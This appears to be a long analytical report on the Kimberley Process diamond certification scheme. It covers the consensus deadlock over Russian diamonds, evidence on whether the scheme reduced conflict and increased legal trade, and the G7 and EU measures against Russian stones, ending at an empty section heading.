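Ukraine and its allies have struggled even to get the war discussed. According to the *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024), Russia "again abused the rules around consensus" that November to stop Ukraine, Britain and others from raising what the war meant for the diamond trade. A year later, the EU's spokesperson regretted that members had been unable to discuss Russia's "blood diamonds".

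Other members have backed Russia. EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026) identifies Russia, Belarus and China as the countries that most consistently blocked discussion in 2022 and 2023. Russia, the Central African Republic and Mali have argued that the war is a geopolitical matter outside the scheme's mandate, according to The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* (2025). The present definition does not cover an invasion by a recognised government, but members are free to discuss changing it, so their argument is a weak reason to keep the subject off the agenda.

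It is less certain how much diamonds matter to Russia's war. Russian mines produced stones worth $2.72 billion in 2025, about 30 percent of the world total by value. EUalive describes their direct contribution to the federal budget as modest compared with that of oil and gas. Losing diamond income would therefore hurt Russia much less than it hurt Angola's UNITA rebels. The EU argues instead that no diamond revenue should finance a war of aggression, however small its share of the cost.

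The 2026 plenary in New Delhi was the fourth in a row to end without a communiqué, the agreed public statement that normally closes the meeting. In 2023 the chair's own statement went only to members and observers, according to the World Diamond Council's *WDC President praises determination*. After the 2025 meeting, factions put out competing press releases, most of which blamed the West. Without communiqués, the public is less likely to see inspectors' recommendations.

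Members now also disagree about who should chair the scheme. In 2025 Israel blocked Qatar's bid to chair it in 2026, and Zimbabwe volunteered but then withdrew. The United Arab Emirates offered to stay for a third year, but South Africa objected that the chair was supposed to rotate, and the 2003 rules had set a limit of two consecutive years. The meeting ended with no chair for 2026, though India eventually took the job. JCK noted that the EU and Russia had both chaired the scheme without complaint in the previous decade, but that a bid from either would now be vetoed immediately. The cost of hosting two international meetings also deters candidates.

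Members can still agree when no government has much to lose. In 2024 they admitted Uzbekistan and lifted the last restrictions on the Central African Republic.

### The failure in New Delhi

Zerouki had expected the definition to wait until the next reform cycle, which starts in 2028. But her successor, Ronnie VanderLinden, told the opening session on 30 November 2026 that members needed "a decision on two words" and did not need three more years of talks.

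Members did not agree on a new definition or on terms to distinguish natural diamonds from synthetic ones. VanderLinden had asked for both. Ukraine tried and failed to put the use of diamond revenue to finance armed conflict on the agenda, and blamed "the Russian Federation and certain other participants". According to IDEX Online, the Civil Society Coalition said members could not agree even on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia's diamonds. VanderLinden did not name the countries that had blocked the definition. The council will ask Ghana to take up the definition as chair in 2027.

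Four days after the meeting, an EU spokesperson called it "untenable" that the scheme remained "paralysed by Russia and its allies". Bin Sulayem had made a similar complaint about the West a year earlier, warning that consensus must not become an "alibi for paralysis". Both complaints are fair, since Russia has used the consensus rule to prevent a discussion, and the EU and its allies have used it to block a decision that most of the members who spoke wanted.

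### Why campaigners left

Some of the scheme's best-known critics had helped to build it. Ian Smillie, who had worked on it for Partnership Africa Canada, left in 2009. A year later he wrote that controls were extremely weak in many of the countries worst affected by war, that smuggling was widespread, and that members had badly mishandled Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Global Witness left in December 2011 over the scheme's failures in Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

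Partnership Africa Canada, by then renamed IMPACT, followed in December 2017. Its director, Joanne Lebert, had wanted stronger internal controls and faster publication of inspection reports, some of them two to three years late. She said in National Jeweler's *Notes on a Plenary* that she got "another working group" instead. She thought the members were making themselves irrelevant by boasting that they had eliminated conflict diamonds when their definition was obsolete.

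The critics' most serious charge is that certificates reassure buyers about harms the scheme does not check for. Smillie argued that the scheme's name amounts to a promise that a diamond has no link to human suffering, whatever the legal definition. Some people in the trade agreed, including the diamond trader Martin Rapaport, who had helped to design the scheme. In December 2009 he complained to the World Diamond Council that Marange stones were reaching the cutting centres with valid certificates. The council's experts had joined the inspection at Marange, but the council had not told traders what they found.

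More recently, the Civil Society Coalition objected when Bin Sulayem said that 99.8 percent of diamonds were conflict-free. His figure, even if correct, relies on the official definition, so it will tend to rise as rebellions become rarer. Ellah Muchemwa, who runs the African producers' association, told JCK that there are far fewer rebel movements than twenty years ago. She also wanted a wider definition, partly because the scheme matters to consumer confidence.

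The coalition has stayed in the scheme, but it doubts that new wording would be enough. It argued in Dubai that, under the present rules, a government could veto any finding that its diamonds were conflict diamonds. It also complained that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit, while others submitted no annual report. In their joint statement of November 2025, IPIS, IMPACT and the coalition preferred laws that make companies check their own suppliers, backed by independent audits. They acknowledged that such checks cannot guarantee security in mining areas without better government.

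### The case for the present rules

African producers have some reason to fear that others would use a wider definition selectively. Western governments already had their own sanctions on Zimbabwe when the scheme debated Marange, and the African association accuses the EU of bypassing the scheme with its own diamond rules. An accused government could probably block a plenary decision against it, but in 2004 the chair removed Congo-Brazzaville from the list without asking the plenary. An importing country might also cite the new definition to justify its own ban.

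Independent experts working from published criteria could make selective use less likely. But they would also have to judge the conduct of armies and police, and the producers object to that. The present wording is also selective, because it protects governments from rebels but does nothing for miners abused by state forces. Bamenjo noted that Ukraine was also defending its sovereignty, since another member had attacked it.

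Industry and many governments also think the existing controls are worth keeping, even with a narrow definition. Zerouki called the scheme indispensable after the Dubai meeting. The EU, one of its angriest members, told the General Assembly in April 2026 that the scheme had helped improve the lives of people who depend on diamonds, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026). The EU has put about €10 million into related projects, including some in West Africa and the Central African Republic. Members that left over the definition would risk losing the certificates and trade statistics.

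The last defence is of the veto itself. Smillie accepted that the scheme had needed consensus at the start to bring in all the major producers and traders. Russia, for example, had warned it would not join a system that exposed its secret production figures.

Smillie thought the scheme had outgrown the need for consensus by 2010. He proposed that members still seek consensus but decide by simple majority if they failed to reach it, and by a 75 percent majority on matters such as suspending a country. Members would need consensus to adopt his plan, so every government that benefits from its veto would have to agree to give it up.

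Majority voting might not have given the critics what they wanted. If only the 30 supporters and six opponents in Dubai had voted, the new definition would have passed with 83 percent of the vote. But that definition would have been the African text, which left out state forces and which the Civil Society Coalition opposed. The EU would then have had to apply a definition it had voted against or leave the scheme.

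## Has it reduced the trade in conflict diamonds?

The Kimberley Process probably reduced fighting in some African diamond areas and brought more stones into legal trade. Supporters often credit it with cutting conflict diamonds from as much as 15 percent of world trade to under 1 percent, but a large part of that fall happened before the scheme existed, and the final figure depends on a very narrow definition of conflict diamonds.

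### Where the percentages come from

The industry usually puts the past share of conflict diamonds in the trade at 4 percent, which is an estimate for 1999. IDEX Online's *PAC Estimates Conflict Diamonds at 0.1%-0.2% of Trade* (2006) reports that Partnership Africa Canada traced this figure to assumed rebel diamond sales of $150 million in Angola, $70 million in Sierra Leone and $35 million in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). The total, $255 million, was just under 4 percent of the $6.8 billion in rough diamonds produced that year.

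The higher figures describe 1996 and 1997, when UNITA held more of Angola's mines. Partnership Africa Canada put the share in those years at 7 to 14 percent, depending on whether UNITA earned all or only half of the $700 million a year cited in UN reports. Global Witness' *The Truth About Diamonds* (2006) equated the same $700 million with 10 percent of world trade and estimated the total at "as much as 15%", without breaking down the other 5 points. Its highest figure for the RUF's income in Sierra Leone, $125 million a year, would add less than 2 points. ODI's *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* applied the 15 percent to world production of $10 billion, which implies $1.5 billion of conflict diamonds, more than twice what UNITA earned in its best years.

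Nobody knew the size of the world total either. Benson calls the production and trade figures from before 2003 "essentially conjecture". But if these estimates are roughly right, the share of conflict diamonds fell by about half or more between 1997 and 1999, before governments first met in Kimberley. Starting the comparison at 15 percent therefore credits the scheme with the effect of UNITA's earlier loss of its mines.

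The low figure originally covered only Côte d'Ivoire. In 2006 UN experts thought the rebel-held part of the country was exporting $9 million to $23 million of diamonds a year, and Partnership Africa Canada divided this by world output of $12.67 billion to get 0.1 to 0.2 percent. An older version of a page on the Kimberley Process website gave the share as less than 0.1 percent, referring only to Côte d'Ivoire. The current version keeps that number but no longer ties it to the country, where the UN embargo ended in 2014.

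Bin Sulayem's claim that 99.8 percent of diamonds are conflict-free could come from the same estimate, since it leaves 0.2 percent. Slater (2016), in *Bloody diamonds entering the market now only 0.2% of global supply*, reported a similar claim from Ernie Blom, the president of the world federation of diamond exchanges. But the Kimberley Process's *KP Basics* gives 99.8 percent as the share of world production mined in member countries. That figure measures the scheme's coverage, and a member country can still export rebels' diamonds. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Mining Weekly's *More than 99% of diamond trade is conflict-free* gave both the coverage figure and a South African minister's claim that over 99 percent of traded diamonds were conflict-free.

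Broader definitions give much higher numbers. One of the broadest appears in *Smoothing rough diamonds* (2020), which reports research by Meike Schulte and Cody Morris Paris on diamonds produced in unethical or unsustainable conditions. The table compares it with narrower measures, and the last row uses the Russian production figures given earlier.

| What counts | Year | Share of world total | Source |
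|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds the scheme officially designates as conflict diamonds | Since November 2024 | None | JCK |
| Diamonds from rebel-held Côte d'Ivoire | 2006 | 0.1–0.2% | IDEX Online |
| Diamonds that bypass or defraud the scheme | 2009 | 4–5% | Civil society estimate, in Global Policy Forum |
| All illicit diamonds | 2006 | Up to 20% | Global Witness |
| Diamonds possibly produced in unethical or unsustainable conditions | 2020 | 10% by value, 20% by weight | *Smoothing rough diamonds* |
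| Diamonds mined in Russia | 2025 | About 30% by value | Kimberley Process statistics |

### The wars ended first

Sierra Leone's war officially ended in January 2002. Angola's ended later that year, after government forces killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi. The certification scheme started in January 2003, so it cannot have ended either war, although the negotiations may have put some pressure on buyers.

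Global Witness said in 2006 that conflict diamonds had declined because of peace agreements. The World Diamond Council's *A Peace Dividend 20 Years in the Making* accepts that the death of UNITA's leader, Savimbi, led to peace in Angola, but credits the Kimberley Process with largely maintaining that peace. This is possible because certificates would have made it harder for a new rebel group to sell diamonds. But with Savimbi dead and UNITA defeated, the peace might have lasted anyway.

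The UN embargoes and De Beers' decision to stop buying most Angolan stones also came before the scheme, and both probably lowered the prices rebels received. The same campaign helped bring about all three, so it is hard to say how much the certificates added.

Falling diamond prices are a poor explanation for the early decline. By the estimates above, the value of world output nearly doubled between 1999 and 2005, which should have made diamond fields more attractive to armed groups. Prices may matter more today, since mines produced $9.2 billion of diamonds in 2025, less than in 2005 even before adjusting for inflation.

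### Did fighting fall in diamond areas?

The most detailed study, *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024), divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and for each year from 1997 to 2013 counted the squares with at least one battle. The battle records came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict.

They then followed rivers up to 600 kilometres downstream from rock that might contain diamonds, and identified 689 squares where people could plausibly find alluvial diamonds. They used geology rather than the locations of actual diggings, which would have been less reliable because war can open or close diggings.

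Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the diamond squares with the change in all the others:

*effect = (diamond squares after − before) − (other squares after − before)*

This removes any change that affected both groups equally. These are the shares of squares that had a battle in an average year:

| Period | Diamond squares | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 8.6% | 3.6% |
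| 2002–2005 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 2006–2009 | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 2010–2013 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Between the first two periods, the frequency of battles fell by 4.8 percentage points in the diamond squares and by 0.5 points in the others, a difference of 4.3 points. Binzel and colleagues report a larger effect, 5.5 points, because they measure from 2001 alone. Both estimates are at least half of the original 8.6 percent.

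The result held up in several tests. A second conflict database gave an effect of 5.1 points. Areas suitable for alluvial gold, which the scheme does not cover, showed no similar decline, so a general improvement in small-scale mining areas is unlikely to explain the decline. Removing the squares with potential for industrial diamond mines left an effect of 4.4 points, so better-guarded industrial mines probably don't explain it either. When the researchers compared squares within the same country and year, they found a difference of 4.5 points in 2002–2005, falling to 2.9 points in 2010–2013.

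The end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone is again the biggest problem. Without those two countries, the effect for 2002–2005 drops to 2.8 points, and the single-year estimates are not statistically significant until 2004. The choice of 2001 as the starting point also matters more here, because diamond areas outside those two countries were unusually violent that year compared with the previous four. Measured against the 1997–2000 average, the published estimates imply an effect of only about 1 point in 2002–2005, rising to 2.7 points in 2010–2013.

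Binzel and colleagues treat 2002 as the scheme's first year because negotiators had asked countries that could issue certificates to start immediately. But in the full sample, most of the fall had already appeared in 2002, before the ban on trade with outsiders took effect. The peace deals explain such a sudden drop better than a few early certificates do. Comparing squares within one country does not fully rule out this explanation, because if Angola's armies had fought mainly over diamond fields, peace would have reduced battles most there, even without certificates.

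Some fighting may also have moved elsewhere. About 33 fewer diamond squares had a battle in an average year after 2001. If all of that fighting had moved to the other 9,439 squares, the share of them with a battle would have risen by a third of a percentage point, too little to notice in the averages. Binzel and colleagues cite research that found fighting moved to nearby areas after the United States introduced a disclosure law for other conflict minerals.

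The study's main measure also leaves out some violence that campaigners care about. In ACLED, a battle is a clash between two organised armed groups. Violence against civilians is a separate category, which would normally include the army's killing of diggers at Marange. Grant, in *The Kimberley Process at ten*, notes that diamonds have led to violence since the 1950s, often when someone tried to punish or deter smugglers in the digging areas. Stricter controls could conceivably increase that kind of violence while reducing battles.

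Other studies disagree. According to Binzel and colleagues, Heffernan (2016) compared countries that had alluvial diamonds with weighted combinations of similar countries and found that the scheme reduced conflict. Berman and co-authors (2017) found no substantial effect, but they mostly studied industrial mines. McCormick's master's thesis, *Diamonds, the Kimberley Process, and Civil War in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2015), found no significant effect on whether civil wars started, but found that wars in diamond-producing countries became shorter. There were few wars to compare, so the end of two long ones around 2002 could strongly affect the finding about length.

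Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the Binzel study. It provides good evidence that battles became rarer in diamond areas and moderate evidence that the Kimberley Process caused this. The effect of the Process was probably smaller than 5.5 points.

### Did more diamonds enter legal trade?

Sierra Leone is the usual example of success. Its ministry of mineral resources recorded these official exports, published in Rapaport's *Sierra Leone*:

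| Year | Value, US$ million | Carats | Value per carat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 31.3 | 331,800 | $94 |
| 1996 | 28.3 | 270,452 | $105 |
| 1999 | 1.2 | 9,320 | $134 |
| 2000 | 10.1 | 77,372 | $130 |
| 2002 | 41.7 | 351,859 | $119 |
| 2003 | 76.0 | 506,723 | $150 |
| 2004 | 126.7 | 691,757 | $183 |
| 2005 | 141.9 | 668,709 | $212 |

The Kimberley Process says on its website that the country's legal exports have risen a hundredfold since the war ended in 2002. By the ministry's figures, exports in 2005 were only 3.4 times their 2002 level. The increase is a hundredfold only when measured from 1999, the lowest year of the war. Exports grew 34-fold between 1999 and 2002, before the scheme began, while the war was ending and the country was introducing its own UN-backed certificate.

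Exports kept growing after 2002, and the scheme probably helped. The number of carats exported rose by 90 percent in three years, and the average value rose by 79 percent. Higher market prices, better stones and more honest valuations could all have raised the average value.

According to Global Policy Forum, an industry review by campaigners named the Kimberley Process as the biggest single reason for the growth in 2004, while officials also mentioned better security and the return of refugees. IMPACT's *Diamond Industry* (2005) reported that illicit mining and smuggling were still thriving and that hardly anyone credited the government's efforts against them. Both accounts can be true, because if buyers abroad refuse stones without a certificate, a smuggler has more reason to export legally even when the police at home do little.

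Industrial mining also contributed. The US Embassy in Freetown (2006) reported that, in the first two months of 2006, exports of alluvial diamonds fell by 48 percent from a year earlier, while exports from kimberlite mines rose by 39 percent. Total exports fell by 28 percent, so kimberlite's share of exported carats must have risen from about 23 to 44 percent. Industrial mines' output is fairly easy to record, so this growth is weak evidence that small-scale diggers had stopped smuggling.

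Some of the stones may have come from abroad. An interviewer for the *Diamond Industry Annual Review Sierra Leone 2006* (2006) suggested to an official that dealers were bringing them in from Liberia, Guinea or Côte d'Ivoire. Usman Boie Kamara, the deputy director of mines, told Rapaport that smugglers had little to gain from this, because Guinea issued its own certificates and Liberia mined almost nothing. He admitted that some of the neighbours' stones were hard to tell apart from Sierra Leone's. He also estimated that smugglers took out less than 10 percent of the country's diamonds, but he had an interest in giving a low figure.

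Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, studied many more countries using a gravity model, which estimates trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the cost of trading. The data covered pairs of countries from 1996 to 2015, according to *Price Responses of Rwandan Tungsten Exports under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2026). Recorded trade was higher when both countries belonged to the scheme, including between small traders, and the difference did not depend on how rich the exporting country was.

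They also found that the scheme reduced recorded diamond exports from countries with internal conflicts, as its founders intended. But customs records leave out smuggled diamonds, so the fall could mean that rebels sold less or that their stones were exported under another country's name. Better records could also explain part of the change after 2003, since Belgium had earlier listed millions of smuggled carats as Liberian.

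Even so, the evidence that the Kimberley Process increased legal trade is stronger than the evidence for any other effect. The gravity study and Sierra Leone's exports both support it, and the DRC's official exports jumped within weeks of Congo-Brazzaville's expulsion in 2004. That timing is hard to explain by peace or rising prices.

### Did rebels earn less?

Legal exports can rise without reducing the money rebels make. A rebel group can tax diggers and let a dealer obtain the certificate, or its stones can be a small part of a trade that is growing for other reasons.

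UNITA's estimated income fell from $700 million in 1997 to roughly $100 million in 2001, and the RUF's war ended, before the scheme began. Since then, according to IPIS, the scheme has officially identified conflict diamonds in only two places, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic. There is little sign of success in either. Estimates of smuggling from rebel-held Côte d'Ivoire stayed between $9 million and $25 million a year from 2006 to 2009. IPIS says importers stopped only a handful of shipments from the two countries while hundreds of thousands of carats got through.

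The scheme may have reduced rebels' income, since smugglers could pass on some of the cost of evading it by paying rebels less for diamonds. Nobody appears to have measured how much less, so there is little direct evidence of a reduction, although the fall in fighting is some indirect evidence.

### Are miners better off?

Sierra Leone's export boom brought the government little money. UN Peacekeeping's *Diamond Exports Set to Jump Start Economic Recovery* (2005) said government income from diamond exports reached $160 million in 2004, but that figure was probably the value of the exports rather than government revenue. GRID-Arendal's *Government revenue from diamond exports in Sierra Leone* puts revenue from diamond taxes and licences in 2004 at $5.2 million, about 4 percent of the ministry's export figure. A quarter of the export tax was supposed to go to mining communities, but GRID-Arendal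 says there were problems distributing it.

Kamara said a contract digger usually earned $2 a day and a meal worth about $1. Over 25 working days, the cash comes to $50, which was the country's average monthly wage at the time. Global Witness reported that many African diggers earned less than a dollar a day. In Sierra Leone, some diggers sold their stones for as little as a fifth of the export value. Kono, the main diamond district, had no electricity after more than 70 years of mining.

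None of these sources shows what the same diggers earned before the scheme, and none of the quantitative studies above measured their incomes, so the evidence is too thin to say whether miners are better off overall. Miners presumably benefited wherever the scheme helped keep armed groups away, but embargoes also took away legal buyers, as in the Central African Republic.

### What data would help?

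The Binzel study stops in 2013, the year the Central African Republic's embargo began. Members later reopened that country's mining areas in stages, so researchers could compare fighting in areas that reopened early and similar areas that stayed closed. They would have to account for members choosing calmer areas first. Repeating the original comparison within countries, with Angola and Sierra Leone left out, would also help, since the main results do not combine these two tests.

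To estimate rebels' income, researchers need the prices that buyers pay at diggings under rebel control and at similar diggings nearby where trade is legal. The difference would show how much the ban costs the seller. UN investigators and local groups already interview dealers in such places and could collect prices regularly.

Members could help by publishing trade data for each pair of countries and by reporting artisanal and industrial production separately. Sierra Leone's figures would be much more informative if they showed how many of the extra carats came from diggers. The most useful evidence on miners' welfare would be repeated surveys of the same households, starting before a country enters or leaves the scheme, with nearby gold diggers as a comparison group.

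## What did the G7 build to keep out Russian diamonds?

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union began closing their markets to Russian diamonds in January 2024. An office in Antwerp now checks larger rough stones entering the EU, and importers of larger polished stones must sign a statement that the stones are not Russian. At the end of 2026 the ban still had large gaps. Russia's diamond industry had shrunk, but a worldwide slump in demand probably caused much of the decline.

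### Why the buyers acted on their own

Russia can block any proposal in the Kimberley Process, but the United States and the EU can refuse Russian diamonds without its consent. The United States alone accounts for more than half of demand for natural diamond jewellery, so a refusal by the main buyers looked like a serious threat.

The EU waited almost two years after the invasion of Ukraine to ban Russian natural diamonds, though it banned gold jewellery from Russia in July 2022 and Russian synthetic diamonds that October. In a guide for traders, the European Commission (2023) explained that a ban works only if "a major part of the world's diamond retail market" applies it. If Belgium had shut out Russian stones by itself, dealers could have sent them through Dubai to Indian factories, and the polished stones could still have reached shops in New York. Antwerp would have lost the business,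 with little effect on Russia's income.

On 6 December 2023 the G7 leaders agreed to restrict imports of Russian diamonds together. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) puts Russia's diamond revenue at about €4 billion a year, including €1.5 billion from imports into the EU. An EU ban alone could therefore have cut that revenue by at most three-eighths, and by less if Russia had found other buyers.

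### What the ban covers

From 1 January 2024 the EU banned imports of diamonds and diamond jewellery from Russia, whether the diamonds were natural or synthetic. It also banned stones of any origin that had passed through Russia. But customs officers usually treat a product as coming from the country where it was last substantially changed, so a Russian stone polished in India counted as Indian. Indian factories polish most of the world's diamonds, so the first ban was easy to get around.

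On 1 March 2024, the EU extended its ban on Russian diamonds to stones of 1.0 carat or more that had been processed in other countries. On 1 September, it lowered the minimum to 0.5 carats and included synthetic stones. The American ban also starts at 0.5 carats, according to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* (2025).

The EU limit applies to a stone's weight on arrival, rough or polished. If a factory in India cuts a 0.9-carat rough Russian stone into a 0.4-carat polished one, the EU admits the polished stone, even though it would have refused the rough one.

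The table shows where the EU rules stood in December 2026.

| Starting date | Rule | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | No diamonds or diamond jewellery directly from Russia | In force |
| 1 March 2024 | No Russian stones of 1.0 carat or more processed elsewhere | In force, with a lower limit since September 2024 |
| 1 September 2024 | Limit lowered to 0.5 carats | In force |
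| 1 September 2024 (planned) | No jewellery made elsewhere with Russian stones of 0.5 carats or more | Postponed, with no new date |
| 1 March 2025 | Kimberley certificates must list every mining country | In force |
| 1 September 2024 (planned) | Full traceability for polished stones | Postponed repeatedly; importers sign a due diligence statement instead |

The delay to the jewellery ban leaves a gap. Importers cannot bring a loose one-carat Russian diamond polished in India into the EU, but they can bring in the same diamond if a jeweller in India has set it in a ring. The Commission says the date for closing this gap depends on what the rest of the G7 does.

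### How a rough diamond gets through Antwerp

Suppose a dealer in Dubai sells a Belgian company a parcel of one-carat rough diamonds from Angola and Botswana. The company needs a Kimberley certificate that names both countries. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) allows the parcel to arrive in another EU country, but the company must then send it to the Diamond Office in Antwerp at its own expense. The requirement changed few trade routes, since Belgium already handled 99.99 percent of the EU's rough diamond imports.

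Officials from Belgium's economy ministry check the stones and the documents, which must show the buyer, the seller, the weight, the value and the route. Because there is no agreed scientific test of origin, they probably rely mainly on whether the documents are consistent.

If they accept the parcel, they issue a G7 certificate, the separate record that rough diamonds entering G7 markets are not Russian. The certificate is a 35-digit number that appears on the import declaration and that the office stores in a registry. If the stones later leave the EU and come back, the importer can show the certificate instead of having them verified again. Other G7 members also accept it as evidence, though they may ask for more. According to AWDC, synthetic stones do not get a certificate, even though the ban covers them.

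The rule about listing countries targets "mixed origin" certificates, which let dealers hide Russian stones among others. According to AWDC, Antwerp made an exception in 2024 for De Beers' mixed parcels because they were known to contain only stones from Botswana, Canada, Namibia and South Africa. Since March 2025 the EU has required every certificate for rough stones of half a carat or more to name the countries of origin, except for stones it has already certified and certain older stock.

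Trading centres that want to sell mixed parcels to Antwerp have had to name the countries of origin, although the Kimberley Process does not require this. A large buyer therefore got more informative certificates without waiting for consensus. But the certificates need not give each country's share. If a dealer replaces 200 carats in a 1,000-carat parcel of Angolan and Botswanan stones with Russian ones, the list of countries will look the same. An inspector would need the dealer's stock records and earlier certificates to find the substitution, and many of these may be in Dubai.

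### Why polished stones are harder

A polished diamond has lost the shape and much of the weight recorded when it was rough, and no Kimberley certificate comes with it. A factory that buys stones from both Botswana and Russia could present a genuine Botswanan certificate for a Russian stone. Unless someone tracks how many polished stones each certificate has covered, the factory could also reuse a certificate for several shipments.

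The G7 planned to keep out Russian diamonds through traceability, meaning evidence that links a stone or parcel to the place where it was mined. Each polished diamond would be linked to certified non-Russian rough diamonds. A system could, for example, scan the rough stone, record the factory's plan for cutting it, and compare both with the finished diamond. It could also flag a factory that sold more polished stones than its certified rough diamonds could have produced.

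The EU postponed mandatory traceability from September 2024 to March 2025, and then to January 2026. Rapaport reported that the Council wanted more work on how to govern the system and on whether G7 members' rules put traders on equal terms. The United States had never publicly committed to the March 2025 date, according to Sara Yood, who heads the Jewelers Vigilance Committee, an American trade group. In December 2025 the Commission was still citing differences in the evidence that countries required.

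Importers of polished stones of half a carat or more now sign a "Due Diligence Statement on Diamond Origin" instead of providing full traceability. They declare that the stones are not Russian and that they have taken reasonable steps to check this and to keep stones of unknown origin apart from traceable ones. The trade's guidance applied from 1 January 2026, but the Council made the statement a legal requirement only on 24 April.

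Importers need some evidence for the statements they sign. AWDC's *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) lists G7 certificates, Kimberley certificates, invoices, transport papers and laboratory reports as possible proof, and tells importers to keep their statements for five years. Officials can ask for the evidence in spot checks. Ine Tassignon, AWDC's spokesperson, told JCK (2025) that a trader who asks a supplier about origin must "keep the email that proves that you asked".

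AWDC describes the duty as a "best effort" obligation, so an importer who made reasonable checks can comply even if a stone turns out to be Russian. The rule is sensible for a small jeweller who cannot inspect a factory in India, but it resembles the industry's System of Warranties, in which each seller relies on the previous one. The main improvement over that system is that officials can demand the evidence, and an importer who knowingly lies is evading sanctions.

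AWDC called this the final phase of the rules. But *Stricter Rules to Outlaw Russian Diamonds* (Jeffay, 2025) described the statement as an interim step towards a digital traceability system, for which the EU had not yet set a date.

### Older stones and the American licence

Traders already held many Russian diamonds when the bans began. The EU exempts stones that were outside Russia before the relevant date, if the importer can prove it. Companies in Belgium can register these stones and obtain a separate "GF" ("grandfathered") certificate before exporting them.

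The United States uses a temporary licence for the same purpose. It covers stones of 1.0 carat or more that were outside Russia before 1 March 2024, and stones of 0.5 carats or more that were outside Russia before 1 September 2024, provided they have not returned there since. The licence was due to end in September 2025, but the Treasury extended it by a year, according to Diamond World's *US extends deadline for Russian diamond import ban by one year*. On 26 August 2026, the Treasury extended it again, until 1 September 2027.

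IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reports that Indian polishers and American importers hold many of the stones eligible for the waiver. Without the extension, they might have had to sell quickly or write down goods they had bought legally. According to the article, these stones are probably well below 5 percent of a year's world supply.

The exemption is fair to those owners, but it makes old invoices valuable to dishonest traders, who could buy a Russian stone in 2026 and match it with papers for a similar one bought in 2023. The opportunity should shrink as the old stock runs out, but each extension gives traders another year to use the papers.

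### Did Russia lose money?

The available figures show a decline in both the Russian industry and Antwerp's trade. This table combines the Kimberley data given earlier with figures from two Russian news reports, Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026) and RIA Novosti's *Стоимость экспорта алмазов странами ЕС снизилась на 26 процентов* (2026). The 2024 figures for Russia and for EU imports are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

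| Millions of carats | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian mine output | 37.3 | 31.5 | −15.5% |
| Russian rough exports | 30.4 | 29.8 | −2% |
| Botswana's mine output | 18.1 | 15.5 | −14% |
| Angola's mine output | 14.0 | 15.2 | +9% |
| EU rough imports | 37.6 | 31.6 | −16% |
| EU rough exports | 40.0 | 29.8 | −25% |

Russia mined much less in 2025 but exported nearly as many carats as the year before. Kommersant attributes the cut to companies trying to support prices. Botswana, which faces no sanctions, reduced its output by almost as much, so weak demand could explain most of Russia's cut. Not every producer cut back, however, and Angola's output grew.

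The ban's effect on Russian revenue is harder to judge. Kimberley data put Russia's 2025 output at $2.72 billion, or about €2.4 billion, well below the €4 billion a year in the Commission's estimate. But the Commission estimated revenue, while the Kimberley figure is the value officials put on newly mined stones. Prices and demand have also fallen for producers outside Russia. Russia was still the largest producer by value in 2025, for the third year running, and its position would probably have weakened if the ban had hurt it much more than its competitors. However, official valuations might not reflect any discount that Russian sellers later gave their customers.

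According to Kimberley Process figures, Russian output averaged about $86 a carat in 2025, and output from all other countries about $96. The $10 difference does not measure the sanctions discount, because mines produce stones of different sizes and qualities. Measuring the discount would require prices for Russian and non-Russian stones of the same size, colour and clarity.

Even those prices would need careful interpretation, because a small gap between Russian and non-Russian stones could mean that cheating is cheap. Suppose a polished stone sells for $2,000 with proof that it isn't Russian, while a matching Russian stone sells for $1,800. If false papers cost $50, including the risk of getting caught, a trader can make $150 by relabelling the Russian stone. As more traders did this, the gap would shrink towards $50.

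It could also mean that Russia has enough other customers. Suppose the countries applying the ban account for 70 percent of world demand, and Russia mines 30 percent of the supply. Traders could send the Russian stones to everyone else and the remaining stones to the G7, and Russia would lose little. Real demand would not divide so neatly, because buyers want particular sizes and qualities, but the ban can be ineffective even if nobody breaks it.

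Both kinds of rerouting would go through cutting centres. India and the United Arab Emirates each import roughly three times as many carats of rough diamonds as the EU, but the public Kimberley totals do not show how many of those stones are Russian. Buying Russian rough is legal in both countries. A trader breaks the ban only by later bringing an ineligible stone into a G7 market, and the totals contain no evidence about that.

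### What happened to Antwerp?

RIA Novosti reported that the EU's rough diamond exports fell by 26 percent in 2025, to $3.19 billion, the lowest value since at least 2004. Imports fell by 20 percent, to $3.53 billion. Nearly all rough diamonds entering the EU pass through Belgium, so these figures largely reflect Antwerp's trade.

The average exported carat was worth about $107, almost the same as in 2024, so Antwerp's loss came mainly from handling fewer stones. Direct Russian imports ended a year before this fall, so their end cannot explain it. The lower weight limit, which applied for only four months of 2024, and the new rule on mixed parcels may have sent some business elsewhere. But global demand was also weak, and the EU totals do not separate the causes.

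Antwerp's traders have mostly objected to the ban's practical demands. In February 2025 AWDC's chief executive, Karen Rentmeesters, welcomed the postponement and said there was "considerable uncertainty" about how traceability would work and who would run it. Ten months later, Tassignon said traders were relieved that the EU did not require a digital platform. Large companies had made good progress on their own systems, but some smaller ones had not started. The delay helped those smaller firms, but it also let competitors who kept less careful records keep selling.

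### Objections from Africa and India

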